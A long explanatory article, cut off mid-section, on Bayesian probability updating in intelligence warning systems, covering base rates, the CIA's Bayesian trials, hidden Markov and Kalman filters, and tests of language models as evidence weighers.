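# Bayesian calibration and online updating in AI-based warning systems

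## What an indications and warning system does with probabilities

Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence that watches for signs that an adversary is preparing an attack or that a crisis is building, and alerts the people who can respond. The United States gave the task its own staff and procedures during the Cold War, when the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was a recent memory. The US Defense Department now calls it "warning intelligence", according to *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning*, a paper from INSA, an association of US intelligence professionals.

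An AI-based warning system takes in satellite images, radar tracks and written reports, compares them with a model of what preparation for an attack would look like, and outputs a probability that an attack is coming. That probability depends on the one the system started with before the evidence arrived and on how heavily it weights each new piece of evidence. Somebody has to choose or estimate both, which is hard to do accurately for an event as rare as a surprise attack.

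### Hypotheses, indicators and the watch

An indications and warning system starts with a set of hypotheses about what the adversary is up to. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, a Cold War paper on the methods of the National Indications Center in Washington, Ramsey and Boerner used seven for the Soviet bloc, ranging from a premeditated surprise attack, through limited war and guerrilla warfare, to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Including a fairly harmless explanation matters because an analyst who considers only one hypothesis can fit almost any troop movement to it.

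The Center also kept a list of 123 indicators. An indicator is an observable event or reading that is more or less likely if the feared event is in preparation. Examples included bombers and tankers moving to forward bases, cancelled leave, new cipher systems appearing everywhere at once, and Soviet scientists calling off visits abroad. The list also included a sudden turn to softer propaganda during a crisis, since Moscow might be trying to lull the other side.

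Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* describes how the staff built such lists. They asked which steps the Soviets had to take before they could fight, and which of those they would take only after deciding to fight. They then sorted the steps by stage, from slow military build-ups to the urgent, expensive moves just before an attack. For example, an embassy employee in Moscow could notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, and either might mean that civil defense was getting ready. Patton reserved the word "indication" for evidence that a listed step was happening.

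A duty officer was in the Center around the clock, and a staff of 25 supported a weekly cycle: screening over the weekend, a draft agenda on Monday, meetings inside each agency on Tuesday, two to three hours of argument in the interagency Watch Committee on Wednesday, and a printed report on Friday. The cycle could be much shorter in a crisis. Patton records occasions when a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the Committee was called to meet.

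Cynthia Grabo, one of the earliest and most influential writers on warning, held that a warning does not exist until a policymaker has received it and recognized it as one. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) traces this principle through decades of later definitions. Patton's colleagues accordingly graded their warnings, from a general unease, through "if they also do this, war may be close", to a flat statement that an attack was coming. The US military's current scale of watch conditions similarly runs from 4, an environment in which a crisis could arise, to 1, an imminent crisis (Proctor, 2024, *The Warning Renaissance*). Even a correct warning can fail to persuade policymakers. Henry Kissinger reportedly told intelligence officials, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* makes the same complaint about Ukraine, where US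 intelligence foresaw the Russian invasion but the policy response fell short of the warning.

Strategic warning comes weeks or months ahead, while the adversary is still preparing, and analysts have to infer intentions as well as observe actions. Tactical warning comes once the attack is under way. For example, a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch, and officials have minutes to respond. Definitions of the two terms vary. Some of the recent ones that Proctor collects put strategic warning at six months to two years and tactical warning at days to weeks, and by 2024 Proctor wanted to drop both terms. US agencies did not always expect much strategic warning. In the national warning estimate of 1966, which *Strategic Warning* quotes, they expected a few hours' notice, if any, of a probable Soviet intent to attack.

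Putting a probability on an invasion warning is harder than putting one on a launch warning because there is less data to check it against. Engineers can test an infrared sensor against repeated real launches, but nobody can rerun the months before an invasion.

### What AI does in these systems now

Machines do the most in tactical warning, but their role is limited even there. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), US early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators then interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it was likely to be a missile. Agahi reports no results from this software. The article presents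 other uses mainly as possibilities, such as matching the infrared signature of a suspected launch against known missiles, or recognizing a faulty sensor by odd patterns in its readings.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked industry for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the requirements. The software should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds with classified reports into one continuously updated picture. It should produce results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two, while handling 20 to 30 megabytes a minute with bursts of up to five gigabytes. It should also issue "confidence-scored alerts", which may go to an analyst or straight into an automated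 workflow. One of the Unit's complaints about existing tools is that they struggle to keep threat models current. It therefore wants online updating, which means revising beliefs or model parameters with each new observation while the system is in use.

The request, with bids due on September 24, is not evidence that anyone can meet it. Its figures concern speed and volume. Bidders should show better speed and accuracy than existing systems, but Peck mentions no test of the confidence scores, such as whether alerts scored at 90 percent turn out to be real nine times in ten. A system could therefore meet every requirement in the article and still produce confidence scores too unreliable to act on.

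Strategic warning made less use of software. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy institute, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, drew on the literature and on interviews with officials, academics and vendors. It concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. Human analysts still did most of the work, and agencies had not adopted AI tools on a large scale. The models that looked further ahead were less precise. Country instability scores covered years, forecasts of how an expected event such as an election would turn out covered months, and predictions of where something would happen covered days to weeks. The two most promising uses seemed to be tracking conflict indicators with more data and laying out the possible consequences straight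 after a shock.

That verdict is twenty months old and may already be too harsh on the models. But the obstacles behind it would also hamper a much better model. Most collections of conflict data held dozens or hundreds of cases at best, while the interviewees wanted tens of thousands, and a leader who acts on impulse leaves little for any system to detect beforehand. *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)* (Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd, 1980) describes a computer aid for warning analysts, designed under a Pentagon research contract. It divides the job into monitoring, threat recognition and projection, and reports that no satisfactory method existed for projection, which is still the weak stage.

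Balakrishnan and colleagues cite successes. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted the invasion of Ukraine, and a US military tool called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. But these successes prove little unless we also know how often the same tools raised false alarms.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Let H be the hypothesis that an adversary is preparing an attack, and E a piece of evidence, such as an alarm. Write P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then

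P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = ( P(H) / P(not H) ) × ( P(E | H) / P(E | not H) )

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the probability before considering the next piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after taking it into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, even if the evidence looks alarming. For a sensor that either alarms or stays silent, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is the hit rate (the probability of an alarm when the threat is present) divided by the false-alarm rate (the probability of an alarm when the threat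 is absent).

Ramsey and Boerner had five experienced judges score 28 of the indicators against all seven hypotheses, from −2 for strong evidence against to +2 for strong evidence in favor. Such scores resemble likelihood ratios on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. But the judges scored how credible an indicator made each hypothesis, and the study did not account for how probable the indicator was or how likely the agencies were to detect it. Likelihood ratios are made up of those probabilities, which CIA analysts later tried to estimate directly. On the eight indicators in the final analysis, limited war and guerrilla war had nearly the same pattern of scores, so, as the formula would predict, these indicators could favor the pair over the other hypotheses but hardly help to choose between them.

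### Why most single alarms are false

This example applies Bayes' rule to a rare event, using invented numbers. Suppose that on a given day the probability that an adversary is preparing an attack is 0.001. This is the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs per period, before considering current evidence. A sensor with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 then goes off.

The prior odds of a dangerous day are 1 to 999. The sensor is right on 95 percent of dangerous days and 99 percent of quiet ones, so the likelihood ratio for an alarm is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The posterior odds are then 95 to 999, a probability of 95 / (95 + 999), or about 0.087. After an alarm, the odds are still more than ten to one that the day is quiet.

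If an adversary is preparing an attack on 100 out of 100,000 days, a sensor with a hit rate of 0.95 alarms on 95 of those 100 days. If it also alarms on one in every hundred of the other 99,900 days, it produces 999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are so many more days without attack preparations. People commonly mistake the hit rate for the probability of an attack given an alarm, when it is the probability of an alarm given an attack.

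A perfect hit rate would raise the probability that an alarm means a real attack only from 0.087 to 0.091. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.001, would raise it to 0.49. Software that removes false missile tracks therefore improves the reliability of a single alarm far more than software that catches the last few real ones, although missing an attack has consequences of its own.

Corroboration helps even more. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also alarms, the odds go up by another factor of 95, to 9,025 to 999, and the probability is about 0.90. If the second sensor stays silent, its silence counts as evidence as well, and the probability drops to about 0.005. How far any of this goes depends on the base rate:

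| Base rate per day | One sensor, alarm | Two sensors, both alarm | Two sensors, one alarm and one silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.47 | 0.0005 |

No one knows which row applies to a real surprise attack. As Balakrishnan and colleagues point out, weather forecasters can treat a cyclone as an extreme case of storms they see all the time. Warning analysts have no such supply of similar cases. The forecasts that long-range models do well are often ones nobody needs. A model that rates Denmark stable and Niger unstable two years out gives policymakers a Bayesian base rate, which most would say they already knew, but no evidence for updating it.

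The figure of 0.90 also depends heavily on the sensors being independent, meaning that on a day without an attack, a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a shared software fault, two alarms give a probability of about 0.46. If every false alarm had a shared cause, and the two sensors also caught and missed the same real attacks, the second alarm would add no information and the probability would stay at 0.087. An adversary who can deceive both sensors at once can create this dependence deliberately.

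Patton's generation had no such table, but they knew what it shows. If each of the Center's 123 indicators had a false-alarm rate of 0.01 a day, and they erred independently, the staff would have seen at least one false indication on about 71 percent of quiet days. Patton looked to patterns of activity for the criteria of a warning situation, and treated an isolated indication mainly as a reason to look for the others that should accompany it.

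Many warning specialists distrust probabilities. Proctor finds advice to consider what is possible over what is probable throughout the literature, including the handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the US military's warning organization. The worry is that an analyst who reports the most likely course of events will miss nearly every surprise. This is a fair criticism of reporting only the most likely outcome, since "no attack" is still by far the most likely after one alarm. But it is a poor argument against reporting probabilities, because an official who hears only "probably nothing" never learns that the probability of attack is now 0.087, which is 87 times the base rate. Whether 0.087 is high enough to act on depends on the alarm threshold, which in turn depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks do.

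### Three meanings of prior, two of calibration

The 0.001 in the example is a prior in the sense of a base rate. When the second sensor goes off, the system's prior for that reading is 0.087, the probability carried over from the previous step. Statisticians who fit the sensor model use "prior" for a distribution over model parameters, such as the false-alarm rate, which nobody knows to be exactly 0.01. If engineers saw three false alarms in 300 quiet days, the true rate could plausibly be 0.003 or 0.025, and a single alarm would then give a posterior of 0.24 or 0.04, respectively. Their prior is the range of rates they found believable before those 300 days, with a weight on each.

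"Calibration" can cause similar confusion because it has two meanings. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given 10 percent happen about one time in ten. Bayesian model calibration means inferring the unknown parameters of a sensor or threat model from data, with their uncertainty. A team can infer those parameters correctly and still report poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose it has the hit rate and the false-alarm rate exactly right but assumes a base rate of 0.001 when the true one is 0.0001. Only about nine in a thousand of the alarms it scores at 0.087 will be real. The sensor goes off roughly four times a year, so even if every alarm were false, it would take about nine years to reject 0.087 at the usual 5 percent level.

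## Revising a belief report by report

A warning staff receives reports over weeks or months, and each one should revise the probability reached after the previous one. To do this with Bayes' rule, the staff uses the posterior from each report as the prior for the next, which statisticians call recursive updating.

The CIA tried Bayesian updating on intelligence questions from 1967 into the mid-1970s. Analysts judged how well each piece of evidence fitted each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combined these judgments. Most of the problems the analysts ran into would also occur in an AI-based system that updates its probabilities the same way.

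### The CIA's trials

The idea came from psychology laboratories. At the University of Michigan, students drew poker chips from a box in which either 60 or 40 percent of the chips were red, and gave odds on which kind of box it was. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a blue chip cancels a red one. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds should be 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, in favor of the mostly red box. The students adjusted their odds in the right direction but not far enough. *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article by the CIA analyst Zlotnick, reports the same caution in an invented war scenario. When the students' own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, they typically said 2 to 1. People seemed better at weighing single pieces of evidence than at combining them, so the CIA's researchers wanted analysts to do only the weighing.

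In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes the live experiment that followed. On August 30, six senior analysts from six CIA offices each estimated the probability of a Soviet attack in September. Their estimates were 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.85.

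Each week in September, the analysts restated their probability of war, which produced an "intuitive" track. Separately, they listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, and the organizers merged the lists and removed overlaps. An event could be something that had failed to happen, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists. For every event on the merged list, each analyst estimated how probable it was if an attack was coming and how probable it was if not. Because the analysts disagreed about some of the raw reports, they also estimated the chance that each event had really occurred. A modified form of Bayes' rule then combined each analyst's estimates with that analyst's Bayesian probability from the week before.

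The Soviets did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian track had stayed below the intuitive one all month, so an official who followed the Bayesian one would have been closer to the truth. For the sixth, who had started at 0.85, the Bayesian track was always above the intuitive one.

This result is only weak evidence for the Bayesian method, because whichever method gives war a lower probability scores better when no war occurs. A forecast of 0.01 every week would have scored better than both methods. Suppose the Bayesian method put the probability of war during the month at 0.10 and intuition put it at 0.25 (these figures are invented). A peaceful month then had a probability of 0.90 under the first and 0.75 under the second, so peace favors the Bayesian method by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. War would have favored intuition by a ratio of 2.5. The six analysts also don't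 provide six independent tests, because they all assessed the same events in September.

Supporters of the method said that its tracks would have risen above the intuitive ones if war had been on the way. That is the claim a warning staff cares about, but a month without a war cannot test it. Fisk valued the method more as a record of how analysts weighed evidence, and did not claim that it forecast better. Before the experiment, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts but had no record of who had considered what. Afterwards, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking that September as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

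Live trials will usually end like this one. As Zlotnick pointed out in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, next week mostly looks like this week, so researchers would have to run many trials to catch a few surprises, which they cannot identify in advance.

The alternative is to replay a crisis that did end in a surprise, as Zlotnick's office did in 1967 with the Cuban missile crisis. The replay started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviets shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. Most pieces of evidence moved the odds only slightly. For example, signs of friction between Castro and Moscow's allies in Havana got a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.2, and boastful hints about what Cuba would have by September got 1.5 to 1. By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against, which agreed with the official estimate at the time. By the end of the first week of October, the odds were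 even.

The people who chose the ratios in 1967 already knew the outcome, so the result is weaker evidence of useful warning than it looks. It also depends heavily on the starting odds, which the evidence as a whole multiplied by ten. Moscow had never sent strategic missiles to any other country, so somebody could reasonably have started at 100 to 1 against, and the same evidence would then have left the odds at 10 to 1 against. Zlotnick saw this problem and suggested that analysts report how far the evidence had shifted the odds, and rerun the calculation with several sets of figures to see whether the conclusion held.

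### Schweitzer's reports and their faults

The CIA went on to use the method for regular reports. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three series by the agency's Office of Political Research, on the possibility of a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between the Soviet Union and China, and a war between Israel and its neighbors. The Middle East series, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976, was the most difficult. Analysts divided their probability among four scenarios for the next 30 days: a Syrian attack, an Israeli attack, an Egyptian withdrawal from the disengagement agreement, or none of these. They generally started by giving "none" a probability of 0.70 to 0.95.

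Schweitzer works through one item with two hypotheses. An analyst gives a probability of 0.10 that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst puts the probability of such a remark at 0.99 if Israel is planning an attack and 0.80 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.24:9, a probability of 0.12.

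An increase of two percentage points seems about right for a remark the minister would probably have made anyway. But eleven independent items of the same weight would take the analyst past even odds, and a talkative government could make eleven such remarks in a month.

None of the feared events on the list happened during the series, so Schweitzer could say only that the Bayesian figures moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. In a critique of the Vietnam series, the CIA (1974) likewise conceded that it could not tell whether the method would have given early warning, because no offensive occurred. It reported that the participants' intuition lagged a week or two behind the formula and then caught up, and took this as a sign that the formula corrects excessive caution. That may be so, but the analysts saw their own lines on a graph every week and may simply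 have got used to them.

The most useful part of Schweitzer's article today is its appendix on what went wrong. The easiest fault to understand is assigning a probability of zero. If an analyst says that an event could never happen under some hypothesis, and it does happen, the probability of that hypothesis becomes zero. No later evidence can raise it, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. To prevent this, Schweitzer's office replaced every zero with a very small number.

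Other problems came from the evidence itself. Some items overlapped, and an analyst who noticed this was supposed to rate only one of them. Some sources were unreliable or lying, and the office left each analyst to allow for this by rating a doubtful item as almost equally likely under every hypothesis. A few participants also shaded their ratings to steer the result. They had done this when the reports printed each analyst's name next to his Bayesian line, so the office moved the names to a separate chart of personal hunches, where analysts were free to express hawkish views.

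Missing evidence was harder to handle because agencies report what happens and seldom what does not. A week in which an adversary did nothing unusual therefore gave analysts few items to rate. The CIA's Vietnam critique describes analysts "frozen" at last week's number in such weeks, even when the lack of reports had changed their minds. Schweitzer's partial remedy was to add an item on how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the reported events would occur and be noticed.

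Old evidence also caused problems. The question was always about the next 30 days, but the running total still included items that analysts had rated months earlier for a different 30-day period. The office therefore used a sliding window. For each report, it went back to the analysts' original starting probabilities and multiplied in only the items from a fixed recent period. From time to time it also asked for new starting probabilities.

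This method depends on people being able to judge conditional probabilities. The CIA found that its Vietnam analysts, who were skeptical or almost hostile at first, grew comfortable with the numbers and needed only half an hour to two hours a week. Lanir and Kahneman (2006), in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, recall a less encouraging trial, in which they asked 19 experts how likely various crises were if the negotiations with Egypt succeeded or failed. The experts found these questions so hard that Lanir lost some of his faith in the approach. Their task was arguably harder than rating a radio broadcast, because they had to imagine a political future several steps away.

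### A hidden state that can change

Stale evidence is a problem with the model more than with the data. The CIA's version of Bayes' rule treats the hypothesis as a fixed fact, like the mix of chips in the box, but governments change their minds. Zlotnick noted that a hypothesis about current Soviet policy is not quite the same in February as it was in January, so the January evidence no longer bears on it in the same way.

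The modern remedy is to describe how the situation can change. A hidden Markov model assumes that the adversary is in one of several states that nobody can observe directly, and that each state produces the observable evidence with known probabilities. The chances of moving to another state by tomorrow depend only on today's state and make up the transition model. A hidden Markov filter then repeats two steps each day.

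The predict step works out where the adversary is likely to be today, before any of today's evidence:

predicted P(state j today) = sum over all states i of P(state i yesterday) × P(i changes to j)

The revise step is Bayes' rule, with the predicted probability as the prior:

P(state j | today's evidence) = predicted P(j) × P(evidence | j) / sum over all states k of predicted P(k) × P(evidence | k)

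When i and j are the same state, the last factor in the first formula is the chance of staying in that state. The denominator in the second formula makes the probabilities add up to one. *What Did Your Adversary Believe?* combines both steps into a single matrix formula. That 2019 paper is about inferring the belief an opponent's tracking system computes from the opponent's actions, and it assumes that the opponent runs exactly this filter.

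*ADAPTD* (2026) applies the filter outside military intelligence, to computer networks under attack. Its hypotheses are that the network is clean or that an intruder got in through a particular subnetwork. Each subnetwork updates its belief first with the transition probabilities and then with its local alerts, and the result determines which subnetworks to block.

### Ten quiet days, then two alarms

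The sensor from the earlier example, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, shows how much the transition model matters. Each day without an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05, so it divides the odds of an attack by about 20.

A warning system starts at odds of 1 to 999 that an adversary is preparing an attack, and it assumes that the adversary will never switch between preparing and not preparing. After ten days without an alarm, the odds drop to about 1 to 10¹⁶. If the adversary starts preparing on day eleven and the sensor alarms every day from then on, each alarm multiplies the odds by 95. The odds are still below even after the eighth alarm and pass even only with the ninth. The belief has saturated, meaning it has become so extreme that new evidence can hardly shift it. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the adversary never switches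 is false here. Ten silent days are excellent evidence that the adversary was not preparing an attack during those days, but much weaker evidence about day eleven.

Now let preparations begin with a probability of 0.001 on any quiet day, and end with a probability of 0.1 on any day once they have begun, because the adversary either attacks or stands down. They then last ten days on average. If p is yesterday's probability, the predict step is

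predicted p = 0.9 × p + 0.001 × (1 − p)

During a quiet spell, the probability that preparations are under way settles at about 0.00005 after each day without an alarm. The predict step raises it to about 0.001 overnight, because preparations may have begun since the previous day. The first alarm raises it from there to 0.091. It falls to 0.082 overnight, because the preparations, if real, may have ended. The second alarm raises it to 0.90.

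| Day | Sensor | Probability if the state never changes | Probability if the state can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | silent, as on days 1 to 9 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00005 |
| 11 | alarm | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.091 |
| 12 | alarm | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.90 |
| 13 | silent | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.17 |

Like Schweitzer's sliding window, the filter discounts old evidence, but it does so gradually. A window gives each item full weight until the day it drops out. In the filter, with these transition probabilities, the effect of old evidence on the current probability halves about every six and a half days if nothing new comes in. A window also limits saturation but doesn't prevent it. If the system in the example used only the last ten days of readings, ten silences would still put the odds at 1 in 10¹⁶, and it would take five alarms in a row to pass even odds.

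The filter also distinguishes silence from missing data, the problem that stalled the CIA's Vietnam analysts. If the sensor is working and stays quiet, both steps run and the probability stays low. If the sensor is off for a week, only the predict step runs, and the probability rises to about 0.006 by the eighth day. An alarm that day would raise it to 0.35, compared with 0.09 after a quiet spell with the sensor working.

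The daily probability that preparations begin matters as much here as the base rate did before. If it is one in ten thousand, two alarms raise the probability that preparations are under way to only 0.46. The probability that preparations end matters far less in this example. If preparations lasted a hundred days on average instead of ten, the result would still be about 0.90. If the adversary's habits change abruptly, the transition probabilities will be wrong until someone notices the change, which changepoint methods are designed to detect.

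The transition model also helps with a puzzle that bothered Zlotnick. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow several times against putting missiles in Cuba. He was trying to make missiles less likely, but a mechanical use of Bayes' rule would raise their odds, because he was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way. Zlotnick had the analyst step outside the method and judge directly how the warning would change even odds. In a hidden Markov model, the warning can go into the predict step, where it makes the Soviets less likely to move from "not shipping" to "shipping". If the warning also shows what Washington already knew, that information belongs in the revise step.

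### The filter at Pearl Harbor

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a filter of this kind to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. The hidden state is the position of the Japanese carrier force. They divided the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance the carriers could cover in a day, and updated the estimated position every 12 hours. The transition probabilities depend on where the force is heading and how urgent its orders are. Assessing them one by one would have taken about 776 judgments. Instead, they used a simple rule that the fleet tends to move to triangles nearer its target.

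The model starts on November 26, when US naval intelligence took a cable to mean that the carriers were certainly near Sasebo, in Japan. It assigns all the probability to the Sasebo triangle and zero to every other triangle. Under Schweitzer's method, those zeros would have been permanent. The predict step avoids this by moving some of the probability to the neighboring triangles within the first 12 hours and spreading it further after that.

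The carriers' radios were silent from November 27. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines reported no sign of any fleet movement, which readers could easily take to mean that the fleet had not moved. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the silence itself carried considerable information. A fleet sneaking up on Hawaii would keep quiet, and a US study from March 1941 had said that a raiding force might arrive there without any warning. US analysts also knew that a fleet in the Mandate islands would have produced a lot of radio traffic. But Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the likelihoods seven decades later, so the case has the same weakness as the Cuban replay. The US could have reasoned this way from documents it had, though an analyst in 1941 might not have picked the same numbers.

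The case also shows that a filter can move probability only between the states somebody has listed, however much evidence it receives. The US Army's July 1941 list of likely Japanese objectives did not include Hawaii, so Blum and Paté-Cornell had to add Oahu as a target themselves.

For quantities that vary continuously, such as the position and speed of a missile, engineers use the Kalman filter. It follows the same scheme, with a best estimate and a variance in place of a list of probabilities. The predict step moves the estimate along the expected path and increases the variance, because the object may have sped up or turned. The revise step is

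new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the prediction and measurement variances. For example, if a filter expects a ship at kilometer 100, give or take 6, and a radar accurate to within 3 puts it at 110, then K is 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8, and the new estimate is 108. In its standard form the Kalman filter assumes that the motion is linear and that the errors follow a bell curve. It can saturate as well. If engineers tell it that a stationary object will never move, K shrinks towards zero with every measurement, and the filter eventually ignores the radar.

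### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the state is known, and intelligence reports often are not. Before 1962, US agencies received more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba from agents and refugees, and aerial photographs confirmed none of them. Even if each report had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, multiplying 200 such ratios would raise the odds by a factor of about 190 million.

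Zlotnick's rule was therefore to count events, not reports. Several reports of one event counted as a single item, and so did a series of broadcasts on the same propaganda theme. The number of reports affected only how confident the analyst was that the event had happened. This prevents the absurd result, but it leaves few items, so the starting odds matter more. Applying the rule also takes judgment. Zlotnick did not want a hundred refugee reports to count for no more than one, and the CIA's Vietnam critique says it was unclear whether a single long report should count as one item or several.

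Blum and Paté-Cornell apply a similar rule to sources, treating those that depend on each other as a single source. This requires extra computation, because when a new report changes how much the analyst trusts its source, the filter has to rerun from that source's first report.

A cruder correction is tempering, which raises every likelihood ratio to a power below one. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used it in tests of an AI forecaster that searches the web, and the best version used a power of 0.35. If five news articles all repeat one report with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying their ratios gives 243, when the right answer is 3. Tempering with a power of 0.35 gives about 7, which is much closer. But five independent reports with the same ratio would also give about 7, when they should give 243. Because tempering applies the same power to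 repeated and independent reports, a tempered system will react too slowly in the rare case where separate sources agree.

Readings from a single sensor can also share a cause. If one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that lasts until the next day, the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 95, and the probability after two alarms is 0.44 instead of 0.90. Engineers can allow for this by adding "sensor faulty" to the list of hidden states. Likewise, if the adversary's preparations are hidden from the sensor, all ten quiet days have the same explanation, and the tenth provides almost no new evidence.

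Dependence between reports can also weaken evidence that looks strong. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already made it nearly certain that the large country is applying heavy pressure of some kind, so the only peaceful explanation left is a bluff. A good bluff also involves moving troops, so the likelihood ratio for the troop movement is close to 1, even though the movement looks like powerful evidence of an invasion. An analyst can therefore update correctly and still get little extra warning from the last and most dramatic signs.

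### Language models as the analysts

Judging how well a written report fits each hypothesis took up the CIA analysts' time. A language model could now do that for thousands of reports a day. Alternatively, it could read the reports in order and give a new probability after each one, as the analysts did for their intuitive tracks.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested language models in a range of scenarios and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise beliefs within a conversation. It concluded that they could handle complex updates if they had suitable tools. In the mock trials in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models came fairly close to Bayesian answers. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, their probability of convicting dropped sharply, even with instructions to use Bayes' rule.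 The order of the evidence should make no difference in a trial, because the defendant's guilt does not change while it is under way. In a warning problem, the date of a report does matter, but only because the adversary may have changed course since then.

Updating may also get worse over a long watch. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games with hidden information updated in a roughly Bayesian way early on, but got worse as the games continued. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave models 100 rolls of a loaded die and switched the favored face halfway through. The models behaved as if they steadily discounted old evidence, which is reasonable when the world can change and protects against saturation. But each model had its own discount rate, which nobody had set to suit the problem. The models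 had 2 to 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so their particular rates mean little now.

An obvious solution is to keep the running probability outside the language model, as *Belief at Risk* (2026) proposes. The model reads the documents and emails and supplies the likelihoods, and an ordinary Bayesian filter updates the probability. This is the CIA's division of labor, with the model replacing the analyst. It also keeps the bookkeeping that Fisk liked, since anyone can look up how much weight each report got.

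Murphy tested a version of it on 80 forecasting questions, with disappointing results. Some questions came from prediction markets, and others were about whether a number such as a share price would rise. For each batch of search results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer turned out to be yes, and again if it was no. Murphy used the ratio of the two ratings as an estimate of the likelihood ratio. Asking for the ratio directly worked worse, because the model exaggerated it and often got the direction wrong. Murphy scored the forecasts on a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 0.5 earns 50. The starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. The best version of the explicit Bayesian method scored 65.7, even though Murphy chose the tempering power on the same questions. The forecaster's own running estimate, which a language model revised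 after each search without any formula, scored 70.4.

So the formula captured only about a third of the improvement the model achieved by judgment. This is the opposite of what the Michigan psychologists found in students, who weighed single items well but combined them badly. A stronger model might give better ratings, and results from everyday forecasting questions may not apply to surprise attacks. Still, a team that wants an auditable filter should expect to lose some accuracy until someone finds a better way to get likelihoods from a language model.

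A warning system could not use Murphy's forecaster unchanged either. The forecaster keeps every probability it submits between 0.02 and 0.98, which prevents Schweitzer's zeros and does little harm on most forecasting questions. But 0.02 is twenty times the base rate in the running example, so a warning system with that floor would overstate the danger on every quiet day.

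## Fitting the sensor and threat models to data

The hit rate of 0.95 and the false-alarm rate of 0.01 in the running example are invented. For a real sensor, engineers estimate the false-alarm rate by counting alarms on days when nothing happened, and the hit rate from tests against real targets. They cannot test against some targets, such as a foreign missile that nobody has watched in flight. For those, they compute the expected sensor reading from a physical model, and fit the model to the launch data they have.

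All of these estimates contain errors, which carry over into the probability of attack. More data will shrink some of the errors, but even unlimited data of the same kind may not remove those caused by a wrong model or a fault shared by every sensor.

### Counting false alarms

In the earlier example, three false alarms in 300 quiet days left the sensor's true false-alarm rate uncertain. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which puts a weight on every possible rate f between 0 and 1, in proportion to

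f^(a − 1) × (1 − f)^(b − 1)

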